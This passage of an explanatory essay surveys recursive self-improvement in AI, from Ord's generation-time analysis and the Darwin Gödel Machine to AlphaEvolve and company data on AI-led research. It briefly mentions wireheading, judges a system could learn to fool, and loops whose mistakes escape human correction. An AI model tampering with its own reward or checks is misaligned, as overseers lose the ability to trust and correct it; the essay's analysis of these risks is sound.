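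In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which he published in August 2026, Ord worked out what these delays do to the mathematics. The usual equation, $dA/dt = kA^{\varepsilon}$, assumes that every gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In a laboratory, a gain helps only once people or machines have built it into a system that does research. Ord calls the time for one trip round this loop the generation time. If the generations take times $T_1, T_2, T_3$ and so on, capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if both of these conditions hold:

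- the total $T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots$ is finite, so that infinitely many generations fit into a limited time;
- the gains from all the generations add up to more than any finite amount.

If only finitely many generations occur before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, the total on that date is also finite.

| Length of each generation | Gain from each generation | After 12 months | After 24 months | Infinite? |
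|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 3.1× | 9.8× | Never |
| 1 month | 10%, then 20%, then 30% and so on | 310× | 81 million× | Never |
| 12 months, then 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on | 100% | 2× | 8× | Never |
| 12 months, then 6, 3, 1.5 and so on | A tenth of the starting level | 1.1× | Infinite | At 24 months |

Growth of 10 per cent a month is exponential. If the monthly rate keeps rising, growth can eventually overtake every exponential without becoming infinite at any finite date. A number greater than 1 that is squared every year grows this way. Someone who knew only that growth was speeding up might fit the usual singularity equation to it and predict a singularity that would never happen.

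In the table's third row, the generations get shorter, but too slowly to produce a singularity. Their lengths follow the harmonic series, which has no finite sum, so about 12,000 generations fit into ten years but no finite period can hold infinitely many. In the last row, each generation adds the same small amount of capability, yet capability becomes infinite after two years because infinitely many generations fit into that time. The growth rate is each generation's gain divided by its length, and Ord's result shows that a singularity depends almost entirely on shortening the generations.

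Nobody expects generation times to reach zero in practice. Some loops are very quick, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that connects it to its tools, but Ord expects these to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same. Suppose each generation is 30 per cent better than the last, and the generation time halves repeatedly from a year but can't fall below a month. After the first four generations, which take 22.5 months, growth will have risen from 30 per cent a year to about 23-fold a year. It then stays at that rate until capability approaches some other limit. Ord thinks it plausible that growth will start at human speed, accelerate, settle into a very fast exponential and finally plateau.

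Ord's theorem rules out an infinity that almost nobody believed in, and growth of 23-fold a year would still be alarming. He says that running the present trend ten times faster, with no change in its shape, would bring many of the same dangers. The result is more useful as a guide to what to measure. An elasticity above 1 over a few months is limited evidence of an explosion, because the elasticity could change. Companies already know how long they take to train a model and put it to work on the next one, and Ord suggests requiring them to report this.

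### Growth spurts and the size of a software explosion

How far an acceleration would go matters more if no singularity is coming. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI will very probably help with some parts of model training much more than others, which would produce temporary growth spurts. A spurt can end because the unimproved parts come to take up most of the resources, or because the improved part has a low ceiling. For example, if the low-level code that runs on a chip already uses 50 per cent of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. The feedback loop might pass every test for self-sustaining acceleration during a spurt and fail them soon afterwards.

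Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, for example in making models run faster, and least with new architectures. If they are right, AI will help least with the kind of change that contributed most in the history Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct. In that history, a single new architecture accounts for 72 per cent of the gains on a logarithmic scale, and most smaller changes each brought a gain of less than a factor of 1.5.

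Cunningham and colleagues report a METR experiment that also looks like a spurt. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors, whose labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, ran into diminishing returns much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run. If each new generation of AI gets further than the last, a series of spurts might look like continuous acceleration over a longer period.

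Davidson and Houlden simulated AI progress after AI had fully automated AI research, using a range of guesses for each parameter, including the initial speed-up. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a chance of about 20 per cent that they would compress more than ten years of progress into less than one.

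A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, with both hardware and software improving. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so three years of progress would multiply it by 1,000 and ten years by 10 billion. Davidson and Houlden quote researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that six years of progress could take a company from 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast, to 30 million much more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast.

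One reader on the forum LessWrong complained that Davidson and Houlden did too little to stress how crude these estimates were, since forty pages of simulation and economic modelling can make guesses look like measurements. The complaint is fair, though the paper makes it easier to see which guesses matter. A thousandfold gain from software alone would be about 13 times the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could find at small scale between 2012 and 2023. They found a 3,360-fold gain at large scale, but most of it depended on the growth in compute. Gains in later stages of training, which they did not study, would make the target easier to reach. Even so, 60 per cent seems high unless automated researchers can find new architectures as valuable as the transformer without much larger computers to test them on.

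## Whether a program can improve itself

Limits on computing power and data matter only if an AI system can build a better one. Some computer scientists have doubted on principle that it can, because a program seems unable to give its successor anything it doesn't already contain.

### The complexity objection

The precise version of this doubt uses algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. A million zeros have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random coin flips almost certainly need a program about a million bits long. If a program with no outside input writes a second program, the second's complexity can exceed the first's length by at most a small constant, because running the first produces the second. If complexity measured intelligence, no such program could write one much more intelligent than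 itself.

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that extends this to long chains of self-improvement. Anyone can reproduce the $n$th program in a chain from just the first program and the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. A million generations therefore add about 20 bits of information, less than three characters of text.

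The mathematics is correct, but complexity is a poor measure of ability. Chess endgame tables list the outcome of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces. They fill terabytes, yet their complexity is tiny because a short program can generate them from the rules. That program would need an enormous amount of computing before its first move, while a player with the tables can move at once. The improvement comes entirely from search and running time, which the theorem does not take into account.

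The objection also leaves out data from outside the program. A single photograph can add more information to a program than a chain of successive programs could gain without outside data in any realistic number of generations. AI laboratories constantly run experiments and collect data, so the objection hardly applies to them.

Yampolskiy also attempts to prove by contradiction that a program can't improve itself. Suppose a program can't solve a problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. He argues that the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. By the same reasoning, nobody could learn calculus, since anyone able to learn it could already do it. The argument confuses what a system can do now with what it could do eventually.

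He also worries that a system may be too complex to understand itself, as a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain. A complete model of itself would also fill its memory, leaving no room for the results. But Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in computer science, guarantees that a program can obtain and use its own code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps. They conjecture that sustained self-improvement requires this ability, and find only partial versions of it in current language models. However, natural selection improved brains without understanding them, and an engineer can test a modified copy of a program without being able to predict what it will do.

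### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change would help. Its initial software has two parts, one that works on the task and one that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the software, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward expected over the machine's lifetime. The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that switching to it now gives higher expected utility than keeping the present code. Once it finds both, the program switches to the new code, which may replace the searcher too.

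Schmidhuber proved that a self-rewriting machine cannot get trapped in a merely local improvement if it switches to new code only after proving that switching is better than keeping its present code. Keeping the present code includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. This result holds only relative to the chosen utility function and only if the axioms are consistent.

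Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can make only the improvements it can prove, and proofs take a huge amount of computing time to find. The machine divides its search time among possible proof-writing programs, giving exponentially less to longer ones. If each step of a program has ten possible instructions, a program with 20 instructions gets about $10^{-20}$ of the time. Even if that program needed only a thousand steps to run, a computer doing a billion steps a second would take about three million years to finish running it. Schmidhuber can still call the search optimal in a technical sense, because the slowdown of about $10^{20}$ doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem.

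Some useful proofs might be easy, such as a proof that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time needed to change it. But most changes to an AI system are harder to prove useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a testing tool that helps a coding agent in one setting and confuses it in another. Schmidhuber argued that where no proof exists, humans can't do much either. This is wrong about AI research, because engineers adopted the transformer after testing it, without a proof that it would work.

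### Yampolskiy's other limits

Yampolskiy's list also includes physical limits on computation and problems that no machine can solve. These restrict how far any system could improve, but the limits in the table might stop a system much earlier.

| Limit | How it might stop self-improvement | How much it matters in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | No method can determine for every possible program whether it has a property such as intelligence | Little, because developers only have to test particular programs |
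| Löb's theorem | A consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness, so it may be unable to certify a successor that reasons as it does | A lot for a machine that requires proofs, little for one that relies on tests |
| The procrastination paradox | A system may postpone a change for ever if making it later always looks just as good | Little, because delay usually costs something |
| Trade-offs | A change may improve chess and worsen poker, and nobody knows how to test for intelligence far above their own | A lot, especially for general ability |
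| Wireheading | A system may tamper with its reward instead of getting better at its task | A lot if it can influence its own test |
| Accumulated errors | Bugs too small to detect may build up over many generations | Unknown, because experiments have covered few generations |

He also describes how self-improvement could run out. A program that makes other programs faster might speed itself up by 20 per cent when first applied to its own code, by 3 per cent the second time, and soon by nothing, because the faster version finds the same improvements sooner but doesn't find better ones.

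Yampolskiy called recursive self-improvement unproven and expected the debate to continue until somebody found an insurmountable obstacle or built a working example. In 2015 he knew of no working example.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and code that lets it run commands and edit files. Only this code, called the scaffold, changes during the process, while the model stays fixed (a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment).

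In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The agent examines records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and keeps it in the archive if it can still edit code. Weak agents stay available as parents because a change that lowers the score may lead to a better agent later. The line leading to the best agent included two such changes.

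After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The system developed more precise ways to view and edit files, and began making several attempts and selecting the best.

Choosing the highest of many noisy scores can make a program appear to improve when it hasn't. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives a formula for this effect when no change helps. If 80 useless changes each left an agent's true success rate at 20 per cent on 60 tasks, with independent errors, about four would appear to set new records, and the best would look about 12 points better than the original. Most of the gain on SWE-bench is probably real, however, because it was much larger than 12 points and the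 system tested its leading agents on 200 tasks. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, and its scaffold improved the results of two other models.

There is also some evidence that earlier gains helped produce later ones. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the original agent make every change, progress soon tapered off. But this version and the self-improving one were soon modifying different agents, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the later agents were at making improvements.

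People chose the goal, the tests and the rules for selecting parents, and the system could not change them. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the result still performed worse than the best closed-source agents. The frozen model also limited what any scaffold could achieve. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training code, but they did not try this because of the expense.

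The design also assumes that agents that are better at programming are better at improving agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how the later Huxley-Gödel Machine avoids relying on this assumption when choosing parents by estimating how well each agent's descendants will do.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves other programs. Language models propose variations on the best programs found so far, an evaluator scores them, and the process repeats. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically supplies the evaluator, along with a description of the problem and a starting program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts spent many months discovering constraints and refining AlphaEvolve's goals, so specifying a goal can take much of the effort.

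AlphaEvolve has improved parts of the process that produces it. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it made one kernel, a piece of low-level code used to train the company's Gemini models, 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve also proposed a circuit change for an upcoming AI chip, and Google Cloud says AlphaEvolve's method of scheduling tasks recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power. These are Google's own figures, but they describe systems in use.

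Making the kernel 23 per cent faster cut Gemini's training time by only 1 per cent, so the feedback loop was still small. The kernel must have taken up only about 5 per cent of training time, and even an instantaneous version would have saved no more than that. Google would need about 69 savings of 1 per cent to halve the training time. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, each saving could make a better AlphaEvolve slightly faster to develop, but 1 per cent is too little to speed up the next discovery noticeably. Improvements of this kind are most likely to produce a growth spurt.

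### Stronger loops in 2026

Newer systems let the program modify more of the improvement process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can edit even the procedure for making modifications. Other systems write feedback for training a model's weights or change the data and training code. But a program that can edit its improvement process won't necessarily make that process better.

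Other researchers had already proposed a way to test whether an improver has itself improved, which Chen and colleagues call a swap test. Researchers give the earlier and later improvers identical starting systems and equal budgets, then compare what each produces. Without this test, a loop might appear to accelerate only because a fixed improver had reached a system that was easier to improve. A better improver might also look worse because the system was approaching its maximum score.

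Chen and colleagues tested whether updating the improver in MetaRSI, a September 2026 system that works on data and training pipelines, led to larger gains. They report that the original improver added 4.9 points to a released system, while the updated one added 7.2 points to an identical copy. Neither improver had access to the test data. This is some of the best evidence so far that improving an improver can make the next gain larger.

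Results for other systems were less clear. STOP, an earlier program that improves programs and was run on its own code, had mixed results in a swap test. AIDE² reported an inconclusive comparison. Hyperagents transferred both the agent that does the tasks and the agent that modifies it, so its experiment could not separate their contributions.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) argues that the main constraint on self-improvement is now the number of self-improvement loops people can set up, more than the ability of the models. More than two-thirds of the self-improving systems it surveyed checked their results against a target that a computer could verify. Across 22 fields, the availability of such checks was a better predictor of which fields had self-improvement loops than the models' skill was. This favours AI research, since a computer can check many of its results.

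### Training on a model's own output

A system that changes its weights often needs new training data, and the easiest source is its own output. But in 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that successive generations of models trained on earlier models' output can lose the variety of the original data and degrade, which they called model collapse. Suppose one sentence in a thousand uses a rare word. A random sample of 1,000 sentences has about a 37 per cent chance of not containing the word. A model trained only on that sample can't learn it, and neither can any model trained only on that model's output.

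Zhang, Yuan and Zhang treat model collapse as a separate barrier to self-improvement that would remain even if a system understood itself perfectly. They cite a finding by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model.

The risk of model collapse depends on how developers use synthetic data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that errors kept growing when each generation's output replaced the previous data. When they added the output to the original data instead, errors stayed within a limit. A rare word in the original data would then never disappear from the training set. This makes synthetic data safer, but it doesn't mean that training on it improves the model.

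Synthetic data can improve a model if something other than the model selects the good examples. STaR, a method from 2022, has a model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers, keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and trains the model on them. If the model solves a kind of problem once in 20 tries, 50 attempts at each problem will produce at least one correct solution about 92 per cent of the time. The selected solutions are much better than the model's usual work. When the model fails, STaR shows it the right answer and has it try to write reasoning that leads to it. The method still needs problems with known answers, and it may keep a bad argument that happens to reach the right one.

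The complexity objection is partly right. A model that trains only on its own unfiltered output gets no new information, but a reliable check adds some each time it rejects a mistake. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* argues that the quality of the signal that replaces human judgement limits how far any self-improvement loop can go.

That signal is weakest when a model judges its own work. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model's judge accepted more and more of the model's answers while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of trying to calibrate a language-model judge. Four rounds of changing what its instructions said achieved nothing, and the only gain came from requiring it to give its output in a certain order. The paper recommends keeping such judges but leaving the final decision to fixed checks that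 a system can't learn to fool. This works well for software, but there is no fixed check for many important qualities, such as whether a research question is worth asking.

### Whether there is a self to improve

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. AlphaEvolve improves one part of Google's training process, and Google's engineers decide whether to use the result. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) notes that some commentators call the discussion of self-improvement a "bait and switch" because it describes faster programming under human control as a system that improves itself. The paper adds that such loops automate typing more than judgement, and that reviewing their output takes increasing work.

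Yampolskiy points out that even a fully automated system could replace most of its original code through repeated rewriting. He suggests that such a system is creating a different system that pursues the same goals better, rather than improving itself. He calls self-improvement direct when a system makes all its own changes, and indirect when several AI systems, or people and AI together, share the work.

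The speed of progress doesn't depend on whether a system improves itself or helps build a different one. If a better model lets a company build the next model sooner, the feedback can be just as strong even if the two models share no code. Treating the organisation, rather than the program, as the "self" that improves doesn't weaken the mathematical case for acceleration.

A self-improvement loop that needs the judgement of people in the organisation can't run much faster than they can provide it. They can also reject a change or stop the process. If they later hand over the choice of goals and tests to the system, the loop may speed up, but its mistakes will be harder to correct. The successor's goals then also matter, because a system that is excellent at AI research could build a successor that is even better at it but has different goals.

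These distinctions also affect how to interpret published experiments. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. The system changed part of itself in 52 of them, changed a component that it later used in 25, and improved something separate in 13. All of these changes may be useful, but improving something separate does not directly help the system with its next task.

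### From one improvement to compounding

One successful round shows that a system can produce a better system. Compounding also requires each new improver to be better at producing improvements than the last. Of the 90 studies, 26 claimed a better improver, but only four ran a swap test with identical starting points and matched budgets. Three of the four found that the later improver was better, and the fourth, STOP, had mixed results.

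A single good run can easily be lucky, yet few of the studies establish even that their results are repeatable. Only 22 per cent independently checked the results of two or more complete runs. Chen and colleagues used an AI assistant for much of the work of coding the studies, and it made more mistakes than their human coders, but the figure was even lower, 14 per cent, in a random sample that people checked. Missing tests don't show that the systems fail, and many of these studies were only weeks old.

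As Chen and colleagues describe them, the four swap tests each compare one earlier improver with one later one. MetaRSI's updated improver added about 47 per cent more points than the original. If every update brought the same percentage gain, successive improvers applied to the same starting system would add 4.9, 7.2, 10.6 and 15.5 points, as long as the test left room for higher scores. If the percentage gain halved with each update, they would add 4.9, 7.2, 8.9 and 9.9 points, and later improvers would never add much more than 11. The first two numbers are the same in both cases, so researchers would have to test a third and fourth improver in the same way to distinguish steady gains from shrinking ones.

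## How much AI research AI systems now do

Those swap tests used small experimental systems. How much AI contributes to the research behind leading models is a separate question, and the evidence on it varies a lot in quality. Randomised trials are the strongest evidence because chance decides when people may use AI, so a difference in results is probably due to AI. The next strongest are tests in which outsiders give an AI agent a research problem and experts judge its work. Companies' measurements of their own research are weaker, since each company chooses what to count and outsiders can rarely check the figures. People's estimates of how much AI helps them are the weakest.

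METR's trials are the strongest evidence but also the least relevant, because they studied programmers working on open-source software in 2025. The company figures and staff surveys cover AI developers using much newer models.

### METR's trials of programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

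On average, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI than without it. The programmers had expected AI to reduce the time per task by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40 per cent.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 per cent, so the effect may have been small even then. The programmers also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. But their mistake about their own speed still matters, because much of the later evidence consists of similar self-estimates.

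METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18 per cent for the returning programmers and 4 per cent for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes that the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two with it.

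This can distort the result a lot. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5 per cent of the time, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. If the programmer submits only the ten short tasks, the trial measures a saving of 5 per cent. Over all 11 tasks, AI reduces the total from 40 hours to 21. The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem, since a participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had held back important or daunting tasks.

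METR also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR concludes that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more.

### Giving an agent the whole question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents directly on research by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' work. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problems. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits separately. The other was how to detect when a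 model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate, without waiting for the correct answers.

Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and GPU credits for experiments. The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed one bug in the agent software, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but otherwise the agents did all the engineering. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made predictions about the engineering had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

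The research was much worse. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent working on the detection problem tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents had started well, with hypotheses that resembled the authors' own early ideas. But they soon abandoned the most ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The agents' AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither agent started again with a new approach, although both had spent less than half of their budget for the model.

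Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, Codex. It found a better dataset but still made no original contribution, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The failures were therefore not limited to one model or one piece of software.

The test used a very small sample of two research questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The agents also had six days for work that had taken people months. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some members of the core team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Even so, the reviewers describe basic errors of reasoning, which are hard to attribute to bias or lack of time. The test shows that agents in mid-2026 could do the engineering for these projects but not the research. It is less informative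 about later models, especially because extra reasoning had already improved the agents' work over earlier runs.

AI-written papers have done better with conference reviewers who did not know who wrote them. One of three papers by the AI system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the successes. Conference decisions also depend partly on luck. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

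### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

AI companies have much better data on their own research, and Anthropic has published some of it. Most of the measures in the table come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which appeared in June 2026. The company introduced the R&D Automation Index in September.

| Measure | What Anthropic counts | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code | Lines added to the company's production code that it can attribute to Claude | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | The number of lines says little about their value |
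| Code per engineer | Lines merged per engineer per day | In the second quarter of 2026, eight times the 2024 level | Almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, according to Anthropic |
| Training-code task | How much faster Claude can make a program that trains a small model | About 3× in May 2025, about 52× in April 2026 | Depends on how inefficient the original program is |
| R&D Automation Index | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Below 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Relies partly on AI to judge AI's work |

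The share of merged code is a cautious estimate of how much code Claude writes, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote and some of the remaining lines came from other programs rather than people. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code. But the figure doesn't measure how many of the decisions behind the code were Claude's.

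The training-code task comes closer to research, because Claude has to propose changes, run the program, time it and try again. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times as fast, so Claude's 52-fold speed-up is far beyond what a person achieves in a working day. Anthropic warns that it would not get the same speed-up on a real training run. The comparison between models is more reliable, since they all start with the same code, and it shows a very large improvement in under a year. But the task is about as favourable to AI as a research task can be, because the goal is fixed and a computer can time the result.

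The R&D Automation Index covers a wider range of work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated its work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full automation). Claude "leads" at AL4, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work reached at least AL3, where AI collaborates under close direction, and none reached AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate work done by AI.

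The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done, so Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* goes too far in calling it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of researchers' time and now take none, the researchers could do about 35 per cent more work. The real gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most other tasks, or smaller, since supervision takes time and Claude may be leading tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

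OpenAI has made a broader claim with a looser definition. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that took four to eight hours.

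OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Naam, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is under way, interprets the company's results on real research tasks as flat. That could be true even though OpenAI has reached its milestone of an AI research intern, because an intern needs to handle only well-defined tasks.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

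The amount of code can rise much faster than its usefulness. AI may write 200 lines where an engineer would have written 50, and code that works may still not be good enough to use. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes it examined, all of which had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified.

Epoch AI has tried to measure the amount of work instead of the number of lines of code. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to make each change to OpenAI's public Codex software. It found that on a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates. This is a better measure than counting lines, but it depends on the models' estimates and doesn't show whether the changes were worth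 making.

AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error in Anthropic's systems. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is a very large gain in speed, but Anthropic says that people use Claude for work that would not otherwise have happened, including long-postponed maintenance like this. If the company had not thought the fixes worth four years of an engineer's time, Claude's work was probably worth less than four years of ordinary engineering.

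Coding is also only part of research. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) modelled a researcher who divides a fixed amount of time between coding and everything else, and asked what faster coding would do for total output. If $\beta$ is the share of time that coding took before AI, $g$ the speed-up per hour of coding, and $\sigma$ the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, the researcher's uplift is

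$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

When $\sigma$ is close to 1, this becomes $g^{\beta}$, and researchers keep spending the same share of their time on coding, so if they produce eight times as much code, they are coding eight times as fast. Overall, they get twice as much done if coding used to take a third of their time, since the cube root of 8 is 2, but only about 1.5 times as much if it used to take a fifth.

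Kwa concludes that the uplift at Anthropic from coding agents alone is plausibly above 2. This is reasonable if each line of code is as useful as before. If the lines are on average only half as useful, the eightfold increase in code is effectively fourfold, and the uplift for someone who used to spend a third of their time coding falls to about 1.6. Extra code may also be of little use without more of the other work that research requires. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, instant coding would make this person at most 1.5 times as productive, and most of the extra code would be wasted.

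Anthropic says code review has become a bottleneck because people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude now also reviews every proposed change at the company. In a retrospective test, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website, which is very helpful but still leaves most of them for people to find.

### What staff surveys can show

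Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answers were that AI made them 3 times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question about value. Value is closer to what matters for AI progress, because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week and learn very little from it.

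The answers may still be too high. METR checked public work by two of the seven people who gave the most extreme answers, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Its own staff, who knew about the mistake programmers made in the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Respondents also estimated that in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown, AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable, though both results could be right because the two groups did different work. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

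The fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's research staff reported in March 2026 has similar problems, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's detailed criticism concerns a smaller survey, which Anthropic had used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so all 16 could have given the most reassuring answer even if they thought the chance was 40 per cent.

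Anthropic also contacted the five people who had initially given a higher answer, then reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The survey's wording, which referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see", may also have influenced people. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the lack of any credible report that the model had automated a field of research.

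This survey was probably biased towards understating what AI can do, whereas the productivity surveys probably overstate it, so correcting every self-report in the same direction would be a mistake. METR recommends larger samples, more neutral wording and questions to managers, who may know better how much more valuable their teams' work has become.

### Whether judgement is the last obstacle

Anthropic and its critics largely agree that AI is very good at carrying out experiments with a clear goal but still much worse than people at choosing goals. Anthropic calls the remaining human advantage "research taste", which includes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. The agents in the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues failed at these things. Anthropic and its critics disagree about how soon AI will acquire such judgement and how much the lack of it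 matters in the meantime.

The best result on the optimistic side comes from an Anthropic project in which AI agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Over about a week, two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents always knew whether they were making progress. Their method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

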